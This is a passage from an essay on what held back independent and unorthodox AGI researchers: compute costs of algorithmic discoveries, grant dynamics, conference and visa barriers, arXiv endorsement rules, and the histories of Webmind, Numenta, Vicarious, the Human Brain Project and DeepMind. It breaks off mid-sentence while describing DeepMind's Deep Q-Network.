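ARC could be a special case, since it gives so few examples to learn from. The methods inside large language models are a harder test of whether small teams can make important discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted how fast the hardware was.

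About half the methods would have been possible on eight H100s, which would cost roughly $175,000 a year to rent continuously at $2.50 an hour each. That is too much for most hobbyists, but less than a tenth of the $2 million that LeCun and Ng received. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed could repeat them in 28 hours, for about $70.

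Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without training a model. But some of the nine needed a lot of hardware at once. One was ZeRO, a way to save memory when training across many chips, whose inventors used machines equal to about 50 H100s. A small team could have thought of ZeRO but would have had trouble testing it.

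The cost of discovery is also rising. Barnett found that compute per discovery grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that took almost no operations. The compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost per discovery nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the typical new method in 2028 will come from a team with about 1,000 H100s.

These figures don't include failed experiments, later tests on larger models, or anything the frontier labs kept secret, so the true totals were higher. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to conserve it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was studying whether legal limits on compute would slow research, thinks scarcity might have pushed people towards experiments that needed less of it.

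### Who benefits from a discovery

A method can be cheap to find and still be worth far more to a rich laboratory. The scaling law from the previous section shows how. If the floor is small enough to ignore, an old method has a loss of A × C^(−α), where C is compute, and a new one has a loss of B × C^(−β). The new method then reaches the same loss as the old one with f times less compute, where

f = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

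When α and β are equal, the last term disappears and everyone saves the same proportion. When β is larger than α, the saving grows with C, so whoever has the most compute gains the most.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which case is more common. An earlier estimate was that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small transformers, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute training required without each one. They then compared transformers of up to 29 million parameters with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time.

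Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute, and they saved about the same proportion at every model size tested. In the smallest models, all the measured changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Generous estimates for better data and other untested changes raised the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, grew with scale. The gain was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at 2023 levels. A later correction to how laboratories divide compute between model size and data brought another 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at 2023 levels. The team concludes that large companies have gained much more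 from new methods than small ones have. New methods may have given someone training very small models only about a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they would expect from better hardware.

The Transformer beat older designs in experiments that one machine could run, so a small team could have discovered it. Correcting the balance between model size and training data took larger experiments, because Kaplan and colleagues had got it wrong in 2020 partly by using models that were too small. A small team might well have repeated their mistake.

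These results depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale the conclusions cover. Gundlach and colleagues add that nobody has put as much effort into tuning large LSTMs as into tuning transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

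In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) attribute more of the progress to data than Gundlach and colleagues did. They trained models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text cut the compute needed 12-fold and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues had put the gain from data at 3-fold at most, but they took that figure from other people's work and measured how well models predict text, not how well they answer questions.

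The larger figure for data would favor small teams, because one person can write a better filter for web pages. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. They also think better model designs helped mainly by making large training runs possible, since bigger networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Experiments on small models can't measure that benefit. Epoch AI's own best guess is that all improvements in methods and data together cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. That range is so wide that none of these studies can reliably estimate how much a good idea helps at the frontier.

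### Getting from a cheap discovery to a job or a following

Old results become cheaper to reproduce, which helps people with small budgets. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. Epoch AI reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, did much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with the same training compute, and infers that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, and compute per dollar rose 38 percent a year, the $4 million cost of developing GPT-3 in 2020 would fall to about $9,000 in 2026, which a determined person could pay from savings.

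But some of these savings depend on models that other people paid for. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger model's outputs and kept 97 percent of its abilities for 3 percent of the training compute. A researcher who wants to try a new kind of mind may have no such outputs to train it on.

A discovery can also get its author a job. Keller Jordan did not work at a frontier lab when he published Muon, a new method for updating a network's parameters during training, in a blog post in late 2024. He had tested it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. OpenAI later hired him. A blog post was enough for Jordan because anyone with the same hardware could check his result within minutes, although Arnaudov had complained that an idea outside the journals and conferences might as well not exist.

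Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, then adapted Muon for larger models and found that it needed only about half the compute of the standard procedure. Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. An individual came up with the idea, but a company with a big cluster showed that it worked at scale.

Outsiders can sometimes benefit from that scale by building on existing models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a program that makes an existing model write down each game's rules as code, test them against what happens, and use them to plan its moves. The program raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from about 13 percent to 95 percent. The team, which had members at two American universities and a small company, didn't need to train anything. Its lead ended in early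 September with Astra's near-perfect score.

All these ideas produced a better score on an existing test within hours or days. Goertzel's AGI toddler and Wang's NARS can't be checked so quickly. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it replaces. An independent researcher with such a method would have no good way to recognise its value and no evidence to show an investor. This is a stronger argument for funding outsiders than the claim that their designs were nearly finished, although it applies equally to methods that will never work at any scale.

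Ilya Sutskever, who told Musk in 2017 that no amount of cleverness could make up for slow computers, now also expects ideas to matter more. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that a new age of research would begin in 2026. The company he founded to take part in it has raised $3 billion.

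## How students, jobs, travel and publication decided who could take part

Even an experiment that costs 67 cents needs somebody with the time to run it, and it achieves little unless other people read about it. A university post helps with both, because it provides a salary, colleagues, students and a name that readers recognise. Independent researchers have to find each of these separately, and those who lack one often miss out on another as a result.

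### Looking for a supervisor

In April 2021 Jose Ignacio Rodriguez-Labra, who was about to finish a master's degree, asked the OpenCog mailing list where to do a PhD on AGI. Vepstas answered that he did not know, that academia seemed to him "still actively hostile to the idea of AGI", and that he had never had a conversation on the topic that went well. Rodriguez-Labra had spoken to a couple of experienced machine-learning professors, who seemed to think AGI was impossible or ridiculously far away. Their disbelief was not unreasonable after decades of failed forecasts, but it was no more help than hostility to a student who needed a supervisor.

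Goertzel could name five possible supervisors: Kristinn Thórisson in Iceland, Claes Strannegård in Sweden, Jürgen Schmidhuber at the Swiss institute IDSIA, and Wang and Rosenbloom in the United States. He called the list incomplete, but he knew of no department with a strong AGI programme. He also warned that each professor might prefer students who wanted to work on the professor's own approach, so a student with a different design in mind might have had even fewer choices.

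Another option was to study under a professor who liked the idea of AGI but worked on something narrower. Goertzel's example was Josef Urban, who supervised Goertzel's son and used machine learning to prove theorems automatically. Goertzel thought such a professor might well accept an AGI student, but might have no scholarship money for one.

Vepstas thought contacts mattered more than any reading list, and called studying AGI alone in a basement a formula for "intellectual suicide". He had worked for years, he felt in complete obscurity, on combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Apart from Goertzel, he knew nobody who was interested. He urged Rodriguez-Labra to write to Geoffrey Hinton, and blind-copied Hinton on his own email. As a graduate student, Vepstas had wanted to study chaos, and somebody suggested that he contact the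 physicist Philip Anderson, but he was too shy to write or telephone. More money would not have changed that, but a well-connected supervisor could have introduced them.

Many of the AGI researchers Goertzel knew had left academia. Some paid their bills with narrow AI for years or decades and worked on AGI on the side. Others set up small AGI teams inside companies that sold something else, as Goertzel had done at Novamente. He added that venture capitalists, through companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, had arguably put more money into AGI than governments had. So leaving a university did not always mean losing support, although the companies with the most money were mainly hiring people to work on deep learning.

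### From a rejected proposal to an empty laboratory

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers mark down very novel proposals. If an AGI proposal is marked down because it sounds odd and isn't funded, the professor who wrote it can't pay students to work on it and has to write the code alone when not teaching. A cognitive architecture with a dozen parts may then stay half-built for years. The professor's next proposal has few results to report, and reviewers can also object to the slow progress.

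Independent researchers are at a disadvantage because many public funders pay universities, not individuals. The European Research Council's Starting Grants are for people who finished a doctorate two to seven years earlier. According to *Getting funded in a highly fluctuating environment*, one study found that early-career applicants for these grants reported about three to five publications a year. Someone with a day job and no co-authors would struggle to match that, even with good ideas.

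This process would also stop bad projects, as it should. To find out whether early money has an effect of its own, researchers have to compare applicants of nearly equal quality who did and did not get it. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) did this for recent PhDs in a €2 billion Dutch grant programme, comparing applicants whose review scores were just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. The scores were so close that chance had a lot to do with who won. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers.

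Bol and colleagues found no evidence that winners did better later because of what they had achieved with the first grant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives two other reasons for the gap: winners had more resources to spend on further applications, and losers stopped competing. Neither effect has to be large to produce a gap. If a winner applies four more times with a 25 percent chance each time, and a loser three more times with a 16 percent chance, the winner can expect one further grant (4 × 0.25) and the loser about half a grant (3 × 0.16 = 0.48).

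Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. Early support makes later support more likely, whatever the merit of the work. It affects readers as well as funders. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* describes the sociologist Robert Merton's argument that researchers tend to choose what to read by the author's reputation, so equally good publications get unequal recognition.

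A British study of medical researchers, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), found something similar to the Dutch result. An early grant led to more research income later but, in the sample as a whole, made no difference to other academic outputs. Women who won a grant did gain more citations and influence than women who did not. If a grant leads to more funding without improving the average winner's research, a long list of past grants is poor evidence of ability.

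*Early-career setback and future career impact* compares junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed funding from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. A near miss brought a more than 10 percent chance of leaving that funding system for good, but those who stayed went on to outperform the narrow winners. The setback may have driven out less determined people or taught the others something. Either way, determination only helps people who can afford to continue, and a university salary makes that much easier.

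These studies support the claim that small early differences grow, but they don't show that AGI researchers narrowly missed funding through bad luck. The applicants in the studies had research training, and their proposals won or almost won. If reviewers ranked an AGI proposal near the bottom, comparing applicants at the cut-off can't show what its author would have done with the money.

### A grant with AGI in its title

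Public funders did sometimes support AGI research. In 2020 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded "A Playground and Proposal for Growing an AGI", led by James Pustejovsky of Brandeis University and Joshua Hartshorne of Boston College. Krishnaswamy (2020), in *Some Grant News*, explains that the team wanted to combine logical reasoning, learning by interacting with an environment, and modern neural networks, using each for the problems it handles best. OpenCog had been proposing a similar approach for years.

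The money came through a competition that began in 2018, when NSF invited anyone aged 14 or older to suggest big questions for research, according to UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *NSF advances 25 projects to explore bold ideas for transformative research* (2020). Experts chose 33 of about 800 entries, and NSF then asked for proposals to develop the themes. NSF listed artificial general intelligence among the topics it funded. A teenager or a hobbyist could therefore suggest a theme, but the 25 awards went to projects by scientists, engineers and educators at 27 institutions.

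The AGI project received a small EAGER grant, which NSF gives for early work on untested ideas. NM EPSCoR's *National Science Foundation funding forecast* lists a limit of $300,000 for these grants. At the $130,000 a year that Goertzel budgeted for each person, that would pay one person for about two years and four months, but his plan called for 165 person-years of work (33 people for five years). In the same post, Krishnaswamy announced a share in a second NSF award, which gave at least 66 times as much ($20 million) to a narrower project, an institute to bring AI into school classrooms.

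Boston College's *Josh Hartshorne Receives NSF Idea Machine Grant* (2020) describes the award as initial funding for a long-term project, and Krishnaswamy hoped it would lead to a larger grant. So by 2020, established academics could win funding for a proposal that used the word "AGI". One award is too little evidence to tell whether their university posts made the difference or attitudes had changed.

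### What it costs to attend

Researchers meet possible supervisors, co-authors and employers at conferences. An employer or a grant normally pays for the trip, but an independent researcher has to pay for it from income or savings.

The AGI Society scheduled AGI-26, the community's 2026 conference, for July 27–30 in San Francisco. A researcher from India or eastern Europe would pay $3,000 to attend, assuming round figures of $450 for a ticket, $1,200 for flights, $900 for five nights in a hotel, $250 for food and local transport, and $200 for a visa and its paperwork. A virtual ticket to AAAI-26, a major AI conference held that January in Singapore, cost $80 for people who booked early, according to IDSL Group's *Payment and Visa Information*.

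| Monthly income after tax (assumed) | Trip to San Francisco ($3,000) | Virtual ticket to AAAI-26 ($80) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 6 months' income | 16% of a month's income |
| $1,500 | 2 months' income | 5% of a month's income |
| $5,000 | 60% of a month's income | 1.6% of a month's income |

The conference ticket is only 15 percent of the cost of the trip, so someone with a free ticket would still have to pay $2,550. Someone with an ordinary job might also have to take unpaid leave.

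The same $3,000 would have paid for the final ARC training run of Jolicoeur-Martineau's small network about four times, or for roughly 4,500 of Vakde's runs. Travel is therefore a minor expense for a researcher who needs thousands of chips, but for someone who works on very small models, presenting a result in person can cost far more than obtaining it.

Registration discounts mostly depend on a person's status. NeurIPS reserves student prices for full-time students and charges a non-academic price to people whose company reimburses them. Independent researchers who pay for themselves may avoid the non-academic price but do not get the student discount. In 2026, ACL charged a fee for presenting a paper, on top of registration, at EACL, its European conference on language technology.

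An $80 ticket let independent researchers follow AAAI-26 without travelling, but authors presenting a paper could not use it and had to attend in person. A few grant-makers help individuals with conference and computing costs. One is the Long-Term Future Fund, but it mainly supports work on reducing catastrophic risks, so safety researchers have a better chance of funding than someone building a cognitive architecture.

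### Visas and remote attendance

Some researchers who can afford to attend a conference still can't enter the host country. When NeurIPS met in Montreal in 2018, Canada refused or delayed visas for many African researchers who planned to attend the conference's workshop for Black people in AI. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, but the pandemic forced it online.

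Conference attendance rules still differ widely. IJCAI, one of the oldest AI conferences, met in Bremen in 2026 and allowed no virtual presentations. If none of a paper's authors could attend, the organisers would remove the paper from the published proceedings. Papers written only by students could qualify for grants towards the cost of attending.

This rule is hardest on people who work alone. Suppose every author needs a visa and each has a 20 percent chance of refusal. A sole author has a 20 percent chance of losing the publication. With three co-authors who apply independently, the chance that all three are refused is 0.8 percent (0.2³), and the risk is lower still if one of them already lives in the host country.

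SIGDIAL, a smaller conference on dialogue systems, was more flexible in 2026. It allowed authors who were refused a visa to present remotely if they could show official confirmation of a visa appointment. But remote presenters paid the same fee as everyone else. Organisers also issued visa support letters only after an author had paid, so authors who needed one had to risk the fee before knowing whether they could travel.

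NeurIPS (2026) spread its conference over three sites for the first time, partly to make it more accessible. It planned to fill extra places from waiting lists in a partly random order, so that people who joined late would still have some chance. Having several sites may help people who can enter one host country but not another, though it does less for those who can't afford to fly to any of them.

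The AGI community opened its meetings to remote audiences early. AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* (2009), the programme for its March 2010 meeting in Lugano, links to free copies of the papers and to recordings of most of the talks. AGI-26 offered virtual attendance, and the AGI Conference planned to stream its workshops live. Anyone with an internet connection, including Arnaudov in Plovdiv, could watch the recorded Lugano talks for free. But viewers couldn't meet a potential supervisor informally by watching a recording, and Vepstas thought that sort of contact mattered most.

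### Getting a paper into circulation

Access to other people's papers used to depend heavily on where you were. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), the astronomer Steinn Sigurðsson recalls that in the 1980s the major physics institutes mailed their new papers only to their friends, because postage cost money. Harvard sent one copy to Princeton or Berkeley, and researchers there fought over it. As a student, Sigurðsson sat in a hallway waiting for a professor to finish with the papers and throw them out.

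In 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote, within a day, the first scripts for the automated system that became arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review and anyone can read them free. Journals still charge for many older papers, but authors often post free copies or send one on request, and a browser extension called Unpaywall finds legal copies. Paywalls were an obstacle for Arnaudov as a teenager without a library, but they are a much smaller one now, and it is harder for an outsider to get other people to read a paper.

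A newcomer to arXiv may need an endorsement from an established author in the same field before posting a paper. The endorser should check that the paper suits the subject and that the newcomer knows the basic facts of the field, but doesn't have to verify the results. Every paper's page has a link that shows which of its authors can endorse. A newcomer may write to a few of them, but arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers at once.

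Until January 2026, a first-time author with an email address from a reputable university or research institution could normally post to arXiv without a personal endorsement. Jones (2026) reports that since January 21, new authors have needed one even if they have such an address. People who have already posted in the same section do not. Under arXiv's *Math Endorsement* rules, a mathematician can still get automatic endorsement with both an institutional address and an earlier co-authored paper. An independent mathematician who has the paper but not the address must ask for an endorsement.

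The January change made little direct difference to most independent researchers, because they already needed an endorser. It took a privilege away from newcomers at universities. But a doctoral student can ask a supervisor for an endorsement, while someone without a post has to persuade a stranger and now competes with more people to do so.

Martin Monperrus receives many endorsement requests and has published a three-step procedure for handling them. The first step is a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity. Monperrus wants to help genuine researchers who lack an endorser, but thinks a bad endorsement harms science. A procedure like this gives outsiders a fair chance, but it depends on the goodwill of the person who receives the request.

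In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv, without success, to let unendorsed authors submit papers provisionally for its staff to review. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account, although the researcher published the correspondence with it. The letter appeared on Zenodo, a repository where any author can get a permanent, dated record without an endorsement. Such a record would help authors prove they wrote something first, which was Arnaudov's worry, but few AI researchers look on Zenodo for new ideas.

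Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted surveys and position papers, which AGI researchers often write, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). This rule may well apply to a paper that presents a broad theory of mind without experiments. Acceptance by a conference would meet the requirement, but the author might have to travel to Bremen. Journals require no travel, but their reviewers may not like unfamiliar ideas.

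Since February 11, 2026, arXiv has also required a full English version of every paper. Previously, an English abstract was enough. Physics Today reports that only about 1 percent of submissions were in other languages, but they included a 2005 French paper on algebraic geometry with 1,212 citations. Arnaudov's early writings in Bulgarian would not have qualified. Translation software has made this barrier much easier to overcome than it was in 2003, although the author still needs enough English to catch its mistakes.

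### The case for keeping the filters

The people who run arXiv have a good reason for all this. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions it received each September:

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The number of submissions took about eight years to double and then only two years to double again, largely because AI tools make papers faster to write. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support requests, or about one for every 4.5 papers. If the volunteer moderators spent just five minutes on each paper, they would need about 3,360 hours a month, which is full-time work for 21 people.

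On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large team can get around it by taking turns submitting. Someone who works alone cannot, but few careful researchers finish more than two papers a month. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

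In an extract published by Library Learning Space (2026), Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the endorsement rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Wijers also said that a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions came from AI. Even before the flood of submissions, an AGI paper from an unknown author was likely to arouse suspicion because of the cranks Vepstas complained of.

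Overworked people filter by reputation because it takes little effort. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that an established author's next paper usually goes through unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. This probably saves a great deal of work and lets through few bad papers. It also gives established authors another advantage unrelated to the paper in hand, much like the one narrow winners gained in the Dutch grant programme.

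The filter does less harm when readers have another way to judge the work. Strangers could quickly test Jordan's Muon and Vakde's small transformer, but a reader would need days to work out whether a theory of mind or a half-built architecture makes sense. Sigurðsson expects AI to produce many correct papers that nobody cares about. As their number grows, readers will have even less time for a long theory by someone they have never heard of.

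## What unorthodox AGI projects achieved when they had money

A few AGI projects outside the mainstream found backers who paid for staff and years of work. If lack of money was the main obstacle for unorthodox designs, these projects should have got much further than people like Arnaudov, who worked alone. The table covers five of them. The Human Brain Project's €600 million is money spent, while the other figures are amounts that projects raised or announced.

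| Project | Years | Money | Staff | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | 1998–2001 | Several private rounds, total undisclosed | Up to 130, about 45 of them on AGI | A thinking machine | Bankruptcy |
| Numenta | Since 2005 | Private money, total undisclosed | A small team | Machine intelligence based on the cortex | A theory, software and the Thousand Brains Project |
| Vicarious | 2010–2022 | More than $100 million raised | Dozens | Human-level AI inspired by the brain | Sale to Alphabet, Google's parent company |
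| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | About €1 billion announced, about €600 million spent | About 500 scientists | A computer simulation of the human brain | Brain maps and research tools |
| SingularityNET | Since 2017 | $36 million raised from tokens, $53 million announced for hardware | Spread over several organisations | Decentralised, beneficial AGI | An early version of Hyperon |

### Webmind

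Goertzel's company Webmind came closest to testing his later plan. Goertzel (2001) recounted its history in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a week after it closed. The first money came from the family of a co-founder, Lisa Pazer, and was enough for a few months. A *Wall Street Journal* column then attracted wealthy readers, whose investments lasted another half-year. Later funding came from a friend's loan, a small venture capital firm in Chicago, and Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, who also became chief executive.

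More than once, Webmind's funding arrived only hours before payday. In early 1999, venture capitalists wanted to invest more than the founders would accept, because the founders expected revenue soon. Few of the investors understood the technology. One venture capitalist pitched Webmind to others as the "best cocktail party investment", since they would have a good story to tell even if it turned out to be a swindle.

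The team's system, the AI Engine, consisted of many small programs that looked for patterns in data and in one another. Modules handled reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. Wang was the first paid employee, and the team took many ideas from NARS. During 1999 the code became so unwieldy that the team decided to rewrite the core from scratch, which a group in Brazil did over the following months.

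The team also tried to make the system learn language by extracting patterns from text. This worked badly, so they turned to databases of grammatical rules that linguists had written. Large language models now learn from text very well, with far more compute and data than Webmind could have bought. In this case at least, the team seems to have given up a promising idea because nobody could yet run it at a large enough scale.

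At the start of 2001 all the modules worked together across many machines, but the system was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another. Even 20 settings with three possible values each give about 3.5 billion combinations, so the team needed to run many slow experiments.

Goertzel expected better code to make the engine several orders of magnitude faster. A Brazilian engineer had just rewritten its most important parts in about 5,000 lines, while the whole system had more than 750,000. Getting the same speedup from cheaper computers would have taken much longer. If compute per dollar grew by 38 percent a year, the same money bought only about 20 times as much compute in late 2010 as in early 2001.

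Goertzel described the engine as three-quarters finished, and Webmind Inc. had scheduled its completion for mid-2002. *A serious case of JustOneMoreBug* (2008), a sceptical blog post, argues that the rest of Goertzel's story makes this hard to believe. In 2010 he estimated that CogPrime, which he considered the same design after years of refinement, was about 40 percent complete. That figure measured new code against a fuller design, but it suggests that in 2001 he did not yet know how much was missing.

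Webmind shut down after an overseas media company negotiated for eight months and then withdrew a promised investment. Part of a replacement round also fell through because of a minor scandal around one investor. Goertzel thought the lost money would have kept Webmind going, though he called it a "cop-out" to blame everything on luck.

Webmind would have put 135 person-years into AGI if 45 people had worked on it for the full three years. The real figure was lower because the team grew gradually, but the $25 million plan called for only 165 person-years, including managers and testers. So Goertzel had already had a good part of the labour he later asked for. That work produced a complete first version, which was too slow to teach, and gave him a much better idea of the engineering involved.

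### Whether the money went to AGI

Goertzel replies that his funds mostly paid for commercial products, not AGI. Webmind's staffing partly supports this, since only about a third of its 130 people worked on AGI at the company's peak. Others built or sold a search engine, a system for sorting documents, and a program that predicted financial markets. Few customers bought them. Investors had seen too many fraudulent market predictors to trust a new one, and many of the internet companies that wanted the document system ran out of money.

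But Goertzel also reports that colleagues outside the AGI team were annoyed at how much time and money the team had used. The products used only parts of the AI Engine, so the team did not have to abandon its main design. His main regret about the funding was that it came in short instalments. Makers of new computer chips can sometimes get several years of funding before they have anything to sell, and he wished he had asked for five years.

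The reply is stronger for the years after the bankruptcy, because the commercial work that followed was not a fair trial of an AGI design. In June 2001, Goertzel and about a dozen former Webmind employees were seeking investment for software to analyse gene and protein data, according to Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001). Novamente, his next company, later paid for the parts of OpenCog that its clients needed.

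Long-term funding can also fail to produce results, as Goertzel pointed out about Cyc, a project that began in 1984 and tried to write down everything a ten-year-old knows. In his view, its team had little to show by 2001 except a very big database.

In December 2017, Goertzel's SingularityNET sold $36 million worth of digital tokens in about a minute, more than he had asked for in 2010. This makes it harder to accept his 2020 explanation that OpenCog had missed its targets for lack of funding. However, the buyers paid in cryptocurrency, which lost much of its value in 2018, so the organisation may have had far less to spend. It also had to pay for the online marketplace it had promised them, where AI programs could buy and sell services.

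In 2024 SingularityNET announced a $53 million investment in computers for AGI research. The announcement does not show how much of the equipment arrived or how much of its computing time went to Hyperon, the rebuilt version of OpenCog. If SingularityNET spent the whole sum, it spent at least 15 times the $3.5 million that the 2010 budget allotted for hardware over five years.

Hyperon Alpha 1 came out at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025. According to the ASI Alliance, which includes SingularityNET, it has a much faster store of linked knowledge and a programming language for AGI called MeTTa. It is fast at finding patterns in sparse data, but denser calculations have to wait for later modules. Goertzel said there was "still work to be done". The same announcement introduced a new blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, so part of the effort was again going into work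 other than AGI.

Hyperon is a set of tools that other people can use to try to build AGI. Its release came with no reported test of general intelligence. Fifteen years after Goertzel budgeted for an AGI toddler, he had better infrastructure for building one but had not built it. His reply explains some of the delay, although by then he was choosing many of the projects himself.

### Projects that copied the brain

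Jeff Hawkins did not have to look for investors in the same way, because he had made a fortune from the PalmPilot, a handheld computer. In 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. They developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a theory in which the cortex learns sequences and constantly predicts what comes next. Numenta also sold software that detected unusual behaviour in computer systems, and later worked on making ordinary neural networks run faster.

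Numenta is a better test of long-term funding than Webmind because its wealthy founder, Hawkins, backed it. After nearly 20 years it had a much richer theory and an early system, Monty, but nothing close to AGI. A larger team might have got further, though Hawkins's small team had far more time than Goertzel's did at Webmind.

George left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. The company raised more than $100 million from investors including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. Its best-known result was a program that read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from machines. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, the team reported that the program solved about two-thirds of the puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA service. Security researchers generally consider such a scheme broken if a program solves 1 percent. The program also needed far fewer training examples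 than a standard neural network, because its designers had built in assumptions about how outlines and surfaces form objects.

This was a real scientific result, but Vicarious did not extend it into a general system. The company moved into industrial robots, which it rented to customers. In 2022, an Alphabet robotics company bought Vicarious for a reported $100 million, and George went to DeepMind.

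George now blames the way start-ups raise money. In Forbes's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), he says that founders have to worry about the next round of funding and "the next demo that will drive the fundraise". Goertzel had the same complaint about Webmind. Both men have an interest in this explanation, but they worked on different designs, and each watched an AGI company turn into something else.

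The European Human Brain Project had no such pressure to sell. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years, and in 2013 the European Commission chose his project for a programme worth about €1 billion. The project eventually cost about €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. About 500 scientists took part.

In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and the following year new leadership replaced Markram's. The project's researchers went on to produce detailed maps of the brain, many scientific papers and a shared computing service called EBRAINS, but they did not simulate a whole human brain.

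Fitzgerald and colleagues counted the Human Brain Project among the largest AGI projects of 2020, but most of its scientists were trying to understand the brain and treat its diseases, so it is little evidence of what CogPrime would have done with the same money. It does show that an approach can get a very large budget even when other experts doubt its basic premise. Demis Hassabis had explained this doubt three years before the project began, in the talk that introduced DeepMind. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he compared copying the brain's physical networks to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors.

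### DeepMind

Hassabis gave that talk in San Francisco in August 2010, two months before Goertzel published his $25 million plan. He said he wanted to build AGI, pausing nervously before the word. His two co-founders were Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. According to TIME, Legg and Hassabis had met in 2009 as researchers at University College London.

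Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence. He hoped to meet Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, says that Legg took Hassabis there and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. So DeepMind found an investor through the circle of AGI enthusiasts that academics avoided.

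Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) describes how Hassabis then interested Thiel by talking about chess at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis said the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel eventually supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

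Personal contact cannot be the whole explanation, since Goertzel had also talked to people who could afford his project. DeepMind initially asked for much less. Its £2 million (about $3 million) would have paid for roughly seven months of Goertzel's plan.

Hassabis also had a record that an investor could assess without understanding AGI. As a teenager he was the lead programmer of *Theme Park*, a game that sold 15 million copies. The Academy of Achievement's *Sir Demis Hassabis* also lists a top degree from Cambridge, a doctorate in neuroscience, and research linking memory to imagination that *Science* named among the breakthroughs of the year. His own games company, Elixir, however, released several flops before he closed it in 2005. But he could still offer a fallback that Thiel would understand, which was for DeepMind to design games to pay for its research.

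Hassabis's own explanation is timing and staff. He told Fortune (2026) that he knew DeepMind would have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years", and that American companies were overlooking the talent in London. Because of the stigma around AGI, a company with even modest funds had few rivals in hiring people who wanted to work on AGI.

The method helped as well. DeepMind's researchers combined neural networks with reinforcement learning and tried them on video games. By 2013 they had a program, the Deep Q-Network, that saw only the pixels on the screen and tried to get the highest score. It worked like this:

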